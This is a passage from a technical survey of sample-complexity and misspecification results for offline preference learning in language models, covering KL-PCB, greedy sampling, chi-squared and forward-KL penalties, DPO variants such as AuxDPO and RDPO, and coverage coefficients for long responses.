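*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* removes both the second round and the all-policy condition by adding pessimism. Its algorithm, KL-PCB (for KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits), takes a fixed set of responses from π_ref with numerical rewards and works as follows:

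1. Fit a reward function ḡ to the data by least squares.
2. For each prompt and response, compute the penalty Γ(x, a) = w · D(x, a), where D is the square root of D² and w is a confidence width of order √(log N / n), for a class of size N.
3. Subtract the penalty to get a pessimistic reward, ĝ = ḡ − Γ. With high probability, ĝ is nowhere above the true reward.
4. Return the policy proportional to π_ref(a | x) exp(ĝ(x, a) / β).

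This is the lower-confidence-bound rule from bandits, except that the learner plugs the corrected reward into the KL formula instead of picking the response with the highest score. For small ε, the learner needs about D² log N / (βε) samples, where D² is now the single-policy coefficient.

The standard analysis of pessimism bounds the loss by the average penalty under the comparator, which gives only 1/√n. The new proof shows that pessimism also fixes the problem of the in-between policy. Imagine moving gradually from the true reward to ĝ. Since every error is an underestimate, the responses with the largest errors lose the most ground, and the policy shifts probability away from them. The average squared error can therefore only fall along the way, so it is largest at the start, where the policy is π_β. This leaves

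J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π_β[(ĝ − r)²] ≤ (4w²/β) · (single-policy D²).

Overestimates, by contrast, can do harm on responses that π_β rarely gives. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, if the reward model overvalues the padded answer by 0.9 and is otherwise correct, the policy gives that answer 24% of the time and loses 0.185. Undervaluing the same answer by 0.9 causes a loss of about 0.000004, because π_β almost never gives it.

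A lower bound in the same paper shows that the number of samples a purely offline learner needs depends on coverage at every accuracy level. On some problems, every offline algorithm needs at least about C log N times the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² samples, where C is the optimal policy's worst-case density ratio. Coverage multiplies the sample requirement here, whereas it added to the requirement when there was a second round of labels. The upper and lower bounds do not quite match because they use different coefficients, D² and C. For a neural network, D can only be approximated by heuristics.

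### Dropping pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) works directly with comparisons and uses no pessimistic correction. The learner finds the reward function r̂ that makes the labels most probable and returns the policy proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/β). This procedure is ordinary RLHF with exact optimization, and it is also DPO if DPO searches only among policies that are optimal for some reward function in the same bounded class.

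The proof replaces coverage with the limit that the KL penalty puts on density ratios, exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, which also holds for the troublesome in-between policy. With Bradley-Terry labels, the theorem requires

n ≥ (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C_data · log(N/δ) / ε.

C_data measures how well the dataset covers pairs of responses from π_ref, and it is 1 if π_ref generated the data. (The paper defines it with the frequencies observed in the dataset, which would make it infinite whenever a possible response is missing. The proof appears to use the distribution that generated the data.)

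The rate in ε is as good as KL-PCB's, but the exponential factor makes the bound grow much faster as β decreases. With a million reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound rises from about 20,000 comparisons at β = 1 to about 13 trillion at β = 0.1. KL-PCB's requirement grows only tenfold over the same range if coverage stays the same.

This also explains why a guarantee for plain RLHF and DPO does not contradict the counterexample of Huang and colleagues. In the counterexample, the KL penalty offers no protection until β exceeds 1/(2 log n). At that value, exp(2/β) equals n⁴, so the greedy bound is vacuous.

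The paper proves a similar result for general preferences, a setting in which Zhang and colleagues assumed unilateral coverage. The exponential term is larger, of order exp(8/β), and even at β = 1 the same settings require about 16 million comparisons. The simulations provide limited evidence about the offline theorems because they test online learning, with six possible responses and β = 1. In these simulations, greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative loss than methods with an exploration bonus.

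### Two regimes for multi-armed bandits

As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the 1/ε² rate for true reward must return. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determined where the change happens when there are S prompts, A responses to each, and no structure connecting their rewards. They use a version of KL-PCB whose penalty depends on how often each response occurs, as in the older bandit rule. Up to constants and logarithms, its loss is the smaller of

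SAC / (βn) and √(SAC / n).

The two expressions are equal when β = √(SAC/n), and both then equal β. The fast rate therefore applies only when the loss is smaller than β.

With S = 1, A = 4, C = 2 and n = 10,000, the formula gives a loss of 0.008 at β = 0.1 (η = 10 in the paper's notation). As the penalty weakens, the loss grows until β falls to about 0.028 (η ≈ 35), after which the loss stays at about 0.028. With more data, the loss levels off at a smaller β, as the table shows for the same S, A and C.

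| β | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.000008 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.0008 |

These figures show how the bound scales and are not predictions. The proof's constants and logarithms multiply the fast-rate entries by about 3,300 when δ = 0.05, so at β = 0.1 the theorem guarantees a loss below 0.1 only with about 2.6 million samples.

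Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, for C above 2 when the penalty is strong and above 4 when it is weak. With a strong penalty, the optimal policy gives many different responses, so the learner has to estimate all their rewards, and the losses from its errors add up.

The lower bound for a weak penalty contains a factor of √A that the classical bound √(C/n) for true reward lacks, because several responses can tie for best. Suppose π_ref picks uniformly among 12 responses, 4 of which are equally good and better than the rest. A learner scored by reward can compete with a policy that always gives one of the four, which has C = 12. The KL-regularized optimum spreads its probability over all four, however small β is, and its C approaches 3 as β shrinks. A problem can therefore have a small C under the regularized definition and still contain many bad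 responses that are hard to rule out.

The factor A limits the result for language models, because a bound that treats every possible response separately is useless in practice. Ji and colleagues leave open the extension to linear and more general reward classes.

### Penalties that need no coverage condition

The results change again under chi-squared regularization. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* studies penalties β E_ref[f(π / π_ref)] in which f is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative is at least some α > 0 everywhere. The chi-squared penalty meets this condition with α = 1, but the KL penalty does not, because the second derivative of z log z is 1/z, which approaches zero as the density ratio z grows.

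For a strongly convex f, the learner can fit a reward by least squares and maximize the fitted reward minus the penalty, without a pessimistic correction. The learner needs about log N / (αβε) samples, with no coverage coefficient, when it is scored by the true reward minus the same penalty. A matching lower bound shows that this rate is optimal.

The reason is how strongly a policy reacts to an error. Under a KL penalty, a small rise in a response's estimated reward raises its probability in proportion to its current probability, which may already be far above what π_ref gives it. Under a strongly convex penalty, the rise is at most proportional to its probability under π_ref. The loss is then at most about

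(1/(αβ)) · E_ref[(r̂ − r)²],

which is the error on the data, with no change of distribution. If the reward model overvalues the padded answer by 0.9 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.081 and the actual loss is 0.034. The same mistake cost 0.185 under the KL penalty.

Such a theorem is consistent with the lower bounds showing that coverage is necessary, because the penalized score already falls when a policy moves away from the data. A good policy that the data cover badly has a large chi-squared penalty, which makes it much less competitive under that score.

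Coverage comes back as soon as the score is true reward. For any comparator π★, removing the penalty from the score adds at most β D_χ²(π★ ‖ π_ref), which equals β(C − 1)/2, where C is the average coverage coefficient. With constants dropped, this gives

J(π★) − J(π̂) ≤ log N / (βn) + β(C − 1)/2.

With the best β, the total is about √(2(C − 1) log N / n). This gives the familiar sample requirement of order C/ε², with the same dependence on coverage as χPO's guarantee.

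If the class has a million reward functions, log N is about 14, and reaching a penalized loss of 0.01 at β = 0.1 takes about 14,000 samples. But getting within 0.02 of the true reward of "always thorough", which has C = 5, requires lowering β to 0.005 and collecting about 280,000 samples. With a KL penalty, too, lowering β to reduce the bias raises the number of samples needed. The 1/ε rates hold for a fixed β and do not measure the true reward of the penalized optimum.

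The paper's simulations agree with the theory. On two-armed bandits designed to be hard, the loss fell roughly as 1/n under both penalties. In a linear problem with three reference policies, poorer coverage raised the loss at every sample size under the KL penalty, while under chi-squared all three policies gave nearly the same loss once there was enough data. The results were less clear-cut in a test with features from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the gap between two reference policies eventually closed under both penalties, though sooner under chi-squared.

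### Reversing the KL divergence

Some of the 2024 methods that added a supervised term to DPO penalized KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). This "forward" KL divergence is an average over responses from π_ref, so it mainly penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses that π_ref often produces. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved the first 1/ε sample complexity bounds for this penalty. An earlier analysis had reached only 1/ε² and required coverage of every policy near π_ref.

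The optimal policy has a different form here:

π(a | x) = β π_ref(a | x) / (λ(x) − r(x, a)),

where λ(x) is larger than every reward for the prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. With accurate rewards and β = 0.1, it gives the thorough answer 76% of the time, the plain one 24% and the padded one 0.14%, compared with 0.004% under the usual penalty.

This penalty offers little protection against overestimated rewards. If the reward model assigns the padded answer a reward of 1.0, the policy gives that answer 74% of the time, and it would do so almost as often if π_ref gave it a probability of 10^−20. Forward KL increases only logarithmically as the policy lowers the probability of common responses, so most of the probability can move to a single rare one.

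The algorithm is therefore pessimistic. It follows the steps of KL-PCB, raises any negative pessimistic reward to zero, and uses the new formula for the policy. KL-PCB's proof does not carry over, because the squared error no longer has to fall on the way from the true reward to the pessimistic one. A general argument from strong convexity also gives a poor result, since the curvature of forward KL can be as small as the lowest probability in π_ref. The new proof works with convex duality and bounds the loss by

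(2/β) · E_π★[(π★ / π_ref) · (r − r̂)²],

where π★ is the optimal policy under the forward-KL penalty. Compared with the bound for KL-PCB, each squared error carries an additional density ratio. The number of samples needed is consequently about C²SA/(βε) with unrestricted rewards and C D² log N / (βε) with a general reward class, using single-policy coefficients. The lower bound is SA/(βε), so the right dependence on coverage is unknown. As β shrinks, the rate returns to 1/ε² here too.

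The theorem also assumes that π_ref gives every response a positive probability. Without this assumption, a policy could move probability to responses that never occur in the data and still have a finite penalty, whereas the usual KL penalty would be infinite.

### Numerical rewards and comparisons

The table below groups the main results by the feedback they assume. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class. Rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1.

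| Method | Feedback in the main theorem | Samples needed | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of labels | numerical rewards or comparisons | D²/β² + 1/(βε) | all-policy |
| KL-PCB | numerical rewards | D²/(βε) | single-policy |
| Greedy sampling | comparisons | e^(2/β)/(βε) | none, if π_ref generated the data |
| Chi-squared penalty | numerical rewards | 1/(βε) | none |
| Forward KL with pessimism | numerical rewards | C D²/(βε) | single-policy |

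The paper that introduced KL-PCB extends KL-PCB and its chi-squared method to comparisons with Bradley-Terry labels, a setting it calls contextual dueling bandits. It uses a version of D² for reward differences and again obtains rates of 1/ε. It proves the forward-KL results and the matching bounds for multi-armed bandits only for numerical rewards.

Zhao and colleagues mention NVIDIA's HelpSteer project as an example of numerical feedback for language models. Its annotators score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Such scores are harder to collect than comparisons and often noisier, but they can tell large reward gaps of different sizes apart, which comparisons hardly can.

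*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* adds this information to DPO. Its data include, besides the usual label, an estimate of how much better the preferred response is, called the rating gap. The simpler of its two main methods, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from the implicit reward gap inside the DPO loss. The policy then has to widen its own gap by that amount to reach the same loss. The other method, ML-RDPO, minimizes the average of

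(DPO loss) + (rating gap − implicit reward gap)² / (2V),

where V is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps. The squared term is equally curved at every gap, so it avoids the flat part of the logistic function that causes the exponential factors in bounds for comparisons. If the noise is normally distributed around the true gap and independent of the labels, the penalized loss is at most of order

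√( C_max · min(e^R R², R² + V) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where R is the largest reward and C_max is the all-policy version of the average coverage coefficient. For R = 5 and small V, the minimum is 25 instead of about 3,700, and the number of samples falls by a factor of about 150. If the ratings are very noisy, the bound is no worse than with comparisons alone, provided that V is set correctly.

Using ratings removes the exponential factor from the bound. A policy's score in the paper is its reward minus the KL penalty, but the proof doesn't use the curvature of that score, so the bound still shrinks like 1/√n. The bound also requires all-policy coverage. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this requirement to coverage of the optimal policy, but the paper reports that the penalty could make training numerically unstable, and the practical versions leave it out.

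The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Zephyr, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and the UltraFeedback dataset, whose ratings come from a GPT-4 model. On two chat benchmarks, RDPO had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of the six model-benchmark pairs and was second or third in the others. ML-RDPO was less consistent but came first in two.

RDPO's performance depended heavily on the weight it gave to the gap between a pair's two ratings. When the paper swapped the ratings in up to 30% of the pairs before training Llama, performance hardly changed with a weight of 1 but deteriorated quickly with a weight of 4. The theory sets this weight from the ratings' average error, which developers usually don't know, so the paper chose it by trying five values on Zephyr. ML-RDPO can also use data in which only some pairs have ratings, and on Mistral it still outperformed DPO when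 half the ratings were missing.

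## 2024 to 2025: when the model class cannot express the reward, or the reward is simpler than the policy

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true reward or the optimal penalized policy. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, because even one with a trillion parameters cannot set the probabilities of all possible responses independently. Without realizability, DPO and RLHF can converge to different policies even with unlimited data.

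### What DPO estimates when no policy fits

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO converges to in this case. Every policy in the class encodes an implicit reward, and the DPO loss selects the one that minimizes

Σ n(a, b) · KL( P_true(a beats b) ‖ P_r(a beats b) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses, n(a, b) is the number of times the pair appears in the data, and P_r is the Bradley-Terry probability under an implicit reward r. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the rewards that its policies can express, and common pairs count for more than rare ones. If the true reward is expressible, the weights don't matter, because the truth fits every pair exactly. Otherwise they decide the answer.

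Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each of them a third of the time, and the policy class has a single parameter θ:

π(1), π(2), π(3) ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1.

Relative to response 3, raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely by the same factor. No policy in the class can rank the responses correctly, with 2 first, then 1, then 3. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO picks a positive θ, because response 1 usually wins. This lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three. The table shows the results for β = 1 and unlimited data.

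| Policy | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, 98% of pairs are 1 against 3 | 64% | 10% | 26% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

With the lopsided dataset, DPO reverses the order of the two best responses and ends up worse than the reference policy π_ref. RLHF searches the same one-parameter class, but with an accurate reward model it does no worse than π_ref, because π_ref is in that class.

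All-policy coverage holds here because no density ratio can exceed 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that such coverage is not sufficient for DPO to succeed. This is compatible with the positive theorem of Song and colleagues, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on responses from π_ref. That assumption fails in the second row of the table, where the implicit reward is wrong by almost 3 on two of the three pairs. The policy class makes this error unavoidable, and good coverage can limit how much the error grows but cannot remove it.

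### Pair counts and the choice of loss

The failure in this example also depends on a dataset that π_ref would not produce. If responses were drawn independently from a uniform π_ref, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve on the reference policy, as the third row shows. Developers lose this protection when they collect comparisons from other models or keep only selected pairs.

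The paper's local analysis helps explain why. When β is large, every trained policy stays near π_ref, and RLHF also becomes a projection, fitting the true reward by least squares with each response weighted by its probability under π_ref. If π_ref generated the pairs and the reward gaps are small, DPO computes nearly the same fit. In the example, βθ approaches −0.5 under RLHF as β grows, while DPO with equally common pairs gives −0.43. The values differ because the logistic curve flattens as the gap widens, so the pair with the widest gap, 2 against 3, has less influence than in a least-squares fit.

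*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) constructs preference losses by applying any convex loss from supervised classification to the difference in implicit rewards. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss (gap − 1)² gives IPO, and the exponential loss gives a previously unnamed method. The squared loss has no flat region, but the labels are still wins and losses, so its best fit for each pair is the win rate minus the loss rate rather than the reward gap. A reward gap of 1 becomes 0.46 and a gap of 2 becomes 0.76, which compresses wide gaps in a different way. On the lopsided dataset, the squared loss gives βθ = 0.42, so it also favours response 1 over response 2. Changing the loss changes the distance that the projection minimizes, but the pair counts still weight that distance.

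### AuxDPO: giving the misfit somewhere to go

AuxDPO, the repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable number δ(a) to the implicit reward of each response and trains these numbers together with the policy. Left unrestricted, the numbers could explain all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

E_ref[ δ(a) ∇ log π_ref(a) ] = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the model's parameters. This condition says that adding δ to the reward would not change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. The numbers can absorb only the part of the reward that makes no difference to RLHF near π_ref.

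In the example, the condition forces responses 1 and 2 to share the same δ. The implicit rewards, including δ, can then match all three true gaps exactly, but only when βθ = −0.5, so the pair counts no longer matter. For β = 1, the resulting policy gives response 2 half the time and earns 2.20. This is more than DPO earns on either dataset but less than RLHF's 2.42, because the argument is accurate only for large β.

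The theorem does not fully apply to large models. A dataset of n comparisons has 2n extra numbers, usually far fewer than the model has parameters. If the gradients for different responses are linearly independent, the condition on the dataset forces all these numbers to be zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty computed on each batch and keeps the numbers from shrinking to zero, so it is better described as inspired by the theorem than covered by it.

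Even so, it did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on either UltraFeedback or questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and measured its accuracy on held-out MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP is another variant of DPO.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
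| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

They also measured how often three models gave the better of two responses a higher probability. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. Its advantage was clear when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if the restricted policy class causes DPO's errors. The gains with full fine-tuning are harder to attribute to correcting misspecification. They did not measure the quality of open-ended responses.

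### Which method suffers from which weakness

RLHF uses one model class for rewards and another for policies, and either can be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO in each case. It assumes unlimited comparisons of responses from π_ref and exact optimization, and scores policies by reward minus the KL penalty.

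| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | both methods find the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

One set of three responses illustrates both lopsided cases. Responses 1 and 2 have reward 1, response 3 has reward 0, and the features of response 3 are the average of the features of the other two. π_ref is uniform.

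Suppose first that the policy's log-probabilities must be linear in the features, which gives the same one-parameter class as in the example of Gopalan and colleagues. The policy can then make the bad response less likely than one good response only by making it more likely than the other. DPO's comparisons push θ equally in both directions, so θ stays at 0 for any β and the trained policy is π_ref. RLHF can favor one good response at the expense of the other. With β = 0.1, it gives the favored response more than 99.99% of the time and scores 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO. If β is above 1/3, the penalty outweighs the gain and RLHF also stays at π_ref.

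When the policy is instead unrestricted but the reward model is linear in the features, the reward model must rate the bad response halfway between the two good ones. Its best fit gives all three the same reward, so RLHF returns π_ref, while DPO finds the true optimum, which scores 0.96.

When the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO return the same policy. Online DPO, which collects labels on responses from the current policy, can do better because the new samples change the weights in the projection. But Shi and colleagues prove that when only the policy class is too small, online DPO can still return the same policy as ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF's objective.

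They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public harmlessness model as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. Online DPO lost to RLHF when only the policy was weak but won when only the reward model was weak. It also won when both were weak, which they attribute to their reward model being the weaker of the two. These experiments are small, and the theory allows either method to win when both models are weak.

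### Counting dimensions

With limited data, a model class that is too large can cause as much error as one that is too small. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features. It scores policies by true reward, so the KL penalty adds a bias to the error of both methods. Shi and colleagues summarize the bounds on statistical error as order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

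DPO's error shrinks faster with n, but it is larger on small datasets when policies have more dimensions than rewards. With d_R = 100 and d_P = 1,000, the two expressions are equal at 10,000 comparisons if β = 1, and at a million if β = 0.1. Below those sizes, RLHF has the smaller bound. Above them, DPO appears better, but its bias shrinks only if β does. Lowering β to about √(d_P/n) balances the two terms and gives DPO an error of order √(d_P/n). Both methods then improve at the same rate, and which has the smaller error depends on whether d_R or d_P is smaller.

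The paper also considers the case where the true reward is not linear but the optimal penalized policy is still in the policy class. RLHF then has an extra error, proportional to the distance between the true reward and its best linear fit, that more data does not remove. For DPO, tuning β can make the corresponding term vanish. This agrees with the second case in Shi and colleagues' table.

A policy has no more dimensions than a reward when both use the same features of a whole response. The optimal penalized policy is π_ref · exp(r/β) up to normalization, so its log-probabilities require exactly the same features as the reward. The policy has more dimensions only when it generates the response one token at a time.

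### A sparse reward can require a dense policy

A reward model reads a finished response and gives it a score. A policy must decide on each token before the rest exists, so it has to know what a partial response is worth. For the KL-regularized objective, that value is

q(next token) = β log E_ref[ exp(r(full response) / β) ],

where the average is over the ways π_ref would complete the response after that token. The optimal policy multiplies π_ref's probability for each token by exp(q/β) and normalizes. Its target therefore mixes the reward with the habits of the reference model. Even if the reward is simple, q can be complicated.

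Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. But the value of a first token also depends on which second tokens are likely to follow it, and this can give all d features a non-zero weight in the policy. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k non-zero weights has a mean squared error in reward differences of order k log d / n. For any estimator that fits the policy directly, the implicit reward has an error of at least order d/n once n is above roughly d². With d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

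The separation holds, but its scope is narrow. Finding the best k features generally requires searching over all subsets of that size, which is infeasible for large d. The efficient alternative, an ℓ1 penalty, has a guarantee of only √(k log d / n), or about 0.008 in this example. This is worse than the 0.001 for DPO, and it stays worse at every sample size where the lower bound applies. So the theorem does not establish an advantage for a reward model that can be fitted quickly. The theorem also fixes the weights for the second token at their true values, and it does not extend directly to three or more tokens.

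The benefit also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model needed between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, k log d is about 1,700, so the error would fall by a factor of only 2.4. Ordinary reward models are also trained without a sparsity constraint.

Their experiment favours reward models more than these figures suggest. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, most clearly on the smaller datasets. Something other than explicit sparsity must have caused that gap.

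### Are rewards easier to learn than policies?

Swamy and colleagues had proposed an explanation a few months earlier. They proved that RLHF and DPO have the same solutions when the reward and policy model classes match. A reward model also cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. It is therefore puzzling that two-stage training usually performs better in practice.

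They first confirmed that the gap was real. On the Reddit summarization task, they trained Pythia models with offline DPO and compared them with an online version that needed no new human labels. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 summaries, a reward model trained on the original comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same optimizer, settings and starting model. The online version did clearly better, and a round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

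This design made it possible to test several rival explanations:

- **Better regularization.** Both versions used the same regularizer, and the gap remained. Swamy and colleagues accept that the coverage argument of Song and colleagues explains part of the usual difference, but not all of it.
- **Easier optimization.** If extra samples simply made a good policy easier to find, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate.
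- **More varied data.** Reward models might benefit more than policies from comparisons collected from many sources. But when one model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o labelled them, the online round still improved on offline DPO.
- **Better generalization.** Reward models did choose better among new summaries. They were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so their advantage was not specific to unfamiliar responses, and its cause remained unexplained.

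"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" (2025) favours the explanation that, for many tasks, checking a response is simpler than writing one. A neural network tends to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even if its architecture could represent complicated ones. Fitting a reward model therefore finds a simple reward, and the reinforcement learning stage searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search all policies. The equivalence theorem does not rule this out, because it compares the exact optima of the two methods, and that comparison does not depend on which functions training finds first.

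If this is right, the gap should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, the summaries had at most two words, so there was little to plan, and the online round added at most about one percentage point. In the second, the labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Predicting those labels in effect requires knowing the reference summary, which is also enough to write it. The online round gave no improvement in this setting.

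Both results fit the hypothesis, but both tasks also differ from ordinary summarization in other ways. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model is not given the reference summary, so its rankings may have been too inaccurate to help. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, but this remains untested. When Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset size, the gap stayed between 10 and 12 points, which they take to mean that the available data are far from enough.

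The two-token theorem of Shi and colleagues proves the hypothesis in one case. The hypothesis remains the best-supported explanation of the gap on this task, but "simple" has no precise definition for a neural network, and nobody has measured the complexity of a real reward or of its optimal policy.

### When the preference curve is unknown

All these comparisons still assume the Bradley-Terry model, whose logistic curve may be wrong. If annotators instead follow a normal curve and three responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the better of two neighbouring responses wins 84.1% of the time, and the best beats the worst 97.7% of the time. Under a logistic curve, these rates imply reward gaps of 1.67 between neighbours and 3.76 between the best and the worst. The two smaller gaps add up to only 3.34, so no logistic reward model fits all three pairs, and DPO has to project even if its policy class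 is unrestricted.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the logistic assumption. It assumes instead that annotators prefer a to b with probability Φ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where Φ is an unknown increasing curve. Statisticians call Φ a link function, but it plays a different role from the link function in χPO. Kallus also replaces the fixed penalty β with a budget κ, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average divergence from π_ref is at most κ. When Φ is unknown, the labels cannot determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward and stretching Φ to match leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Doubling the rewards would change the optimal policy under a fixed β, but not under a fixed budget.

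If the policy class contains the optimal policy, the probability that a beats b is then some increasing function of the difference in that policy's implicit rewards. Econometricians call this a single-index model, since everything about the prompt and the two responses enters through one number. The learner has to find the policy and the curve together, and Kallus develops three ways to do it:

- Profiling fits the best increasing curve for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. The policy converges to the optimum, but the theorem gives no rate, and the loss can be too rough to optimize easily.
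- Orthogonalizing estimates the curve by a one-dimensional regression of the labels on the implicit reward gaps, then substitutes the estimate into the likelihood. A small error in the curve has only a second-order effect on the policy.
- Ranking avoids estimating the curve and relies on the order of the implicit reward gaps, since pairs with larger gaps should be won more often.

In each case, the last step rescales the implicit reward until the policy uses exactly its divergence budget.

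The gaps between responses can be determined even when the curve is arbitrary, provided a prompt has at least three responses and the data contain enough gaps of different sizes. The gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Multiplying every gap by the same constant is then the only transformation that preserves these sums, and the budget determines the constant. With only two responses, bending the curve can compensate for any change in the size of the gap.

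The analysis allows a range of divergences, including the mixture of KL and chi-squared used in χPO. It requires no separate coverage condition if π_ref generated the data, because a policy within the budget can produce only responses that π_ref can produce. But the bound on policy error in terms of implicit reward error assumes a minimum probability for every response that π_ref can produce, and its constant may depend on that minimum. The minimum is vanishingly small for long responses, so the bound may still depend on coverage through its constant.

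Kallus tested the methods on synthetic data and, as a proof of concept, on Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback, and found that they were robust to a wrong curve, as the theory predicts. The guarantees still assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that a single reward underlies the labels. Leaving the curve unknown can protect against mistakes about how noisy annotators are at each reward gap, but it cannot account for preference cycles.

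## 2025: how much coverage language models have

The earlier sample-size bounds are useful only if their coverage coefficients are reasonably small. For the same pair of language model policies, one coefficient can be in the hundreds of millions while another is below 10. A coefficient's size depends on how it treats rare responses and on the choice of comparator.

### Long responses

A density ratio of 1.1 per token compounds to about 190 million over a 200-token response. No policy can have this ratio on every token of every response, because probabilities sum to one. Suppose each token is either A or B, with probability 50% each under π_ref, and 55% for A and 45% for B under a policy π. The ratio is then 1.1 for each A and 0.9 for each B. The ratio for the whole response reaches 190 million only if all 200 tokens are A, which happens under π with probability about 10^−52.

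| Measure | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ratio | 190 million | 6 × 10^82 |
| Average coefficient C | 7.3 | 440 million |
| Share of π's responses with a ratio of at least 100 | 0.6% | 88% |
| Feature-based coefficient | 1 | 10 |

Each token multiplies the average coefficient by 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01, and 1.01^200 is 7.3. The feature-based row assumes that the reward depends linearly on the number of A tokens, so the learner estimates only one slope. Its coefficient is the squared error in π's average reward, relative to π_ref's, divided by the mean squared error in reward differences on the data. This coefficient grows in proportion to length instead of exponentially.

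For responses of 2,000 tokens, every measure based on density ratios is bad. *VESPO* (2026), a method for training on responses from an older version of the model, starts from the fact that the variance of the whole-response ratio grows exponentially with length. When responses are sampled from π_ref, this variance is exactly C − 1. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that the ratios can span several orders of magnitude on long agentic traces, even when the two models differ little on each token.

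However, only tokens on which the policies differ contribute to the density-ratio measures. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the preceding text nearly determines most tokens. If only 200 of the 2,000 tokens were real choices, the density-ratio measures would have the values in the 200-token column.

The choice of comparator affects the coefficient even more. A policy that always gives one particular long answer has a very large coefficient, because π_ref gives any particular long answer a very low probability. But if a quarter of π_ref's responses to a maths problem are correct, a policy that samples from π_ref and keeps only the correct ones has a density ratio of 4 on each of them, whatever their length, so its coefficient is 4.

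A few badly covered responses can also inflate C while barely affecting expected reward. Suppose a comparator spends 0.1% of its probability on a response that π_ref gives with probability 10^−20, and its probability ratio to π_ref is 5 on every other response it gives. That response raises C to about 10^14. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, removing it from the comparator lowers expected reward by at most 0.001 and brings C down to about 5. A guarantee that holds for every comparator, such as χPO's, remains useful because it also applies to this modified comparator.

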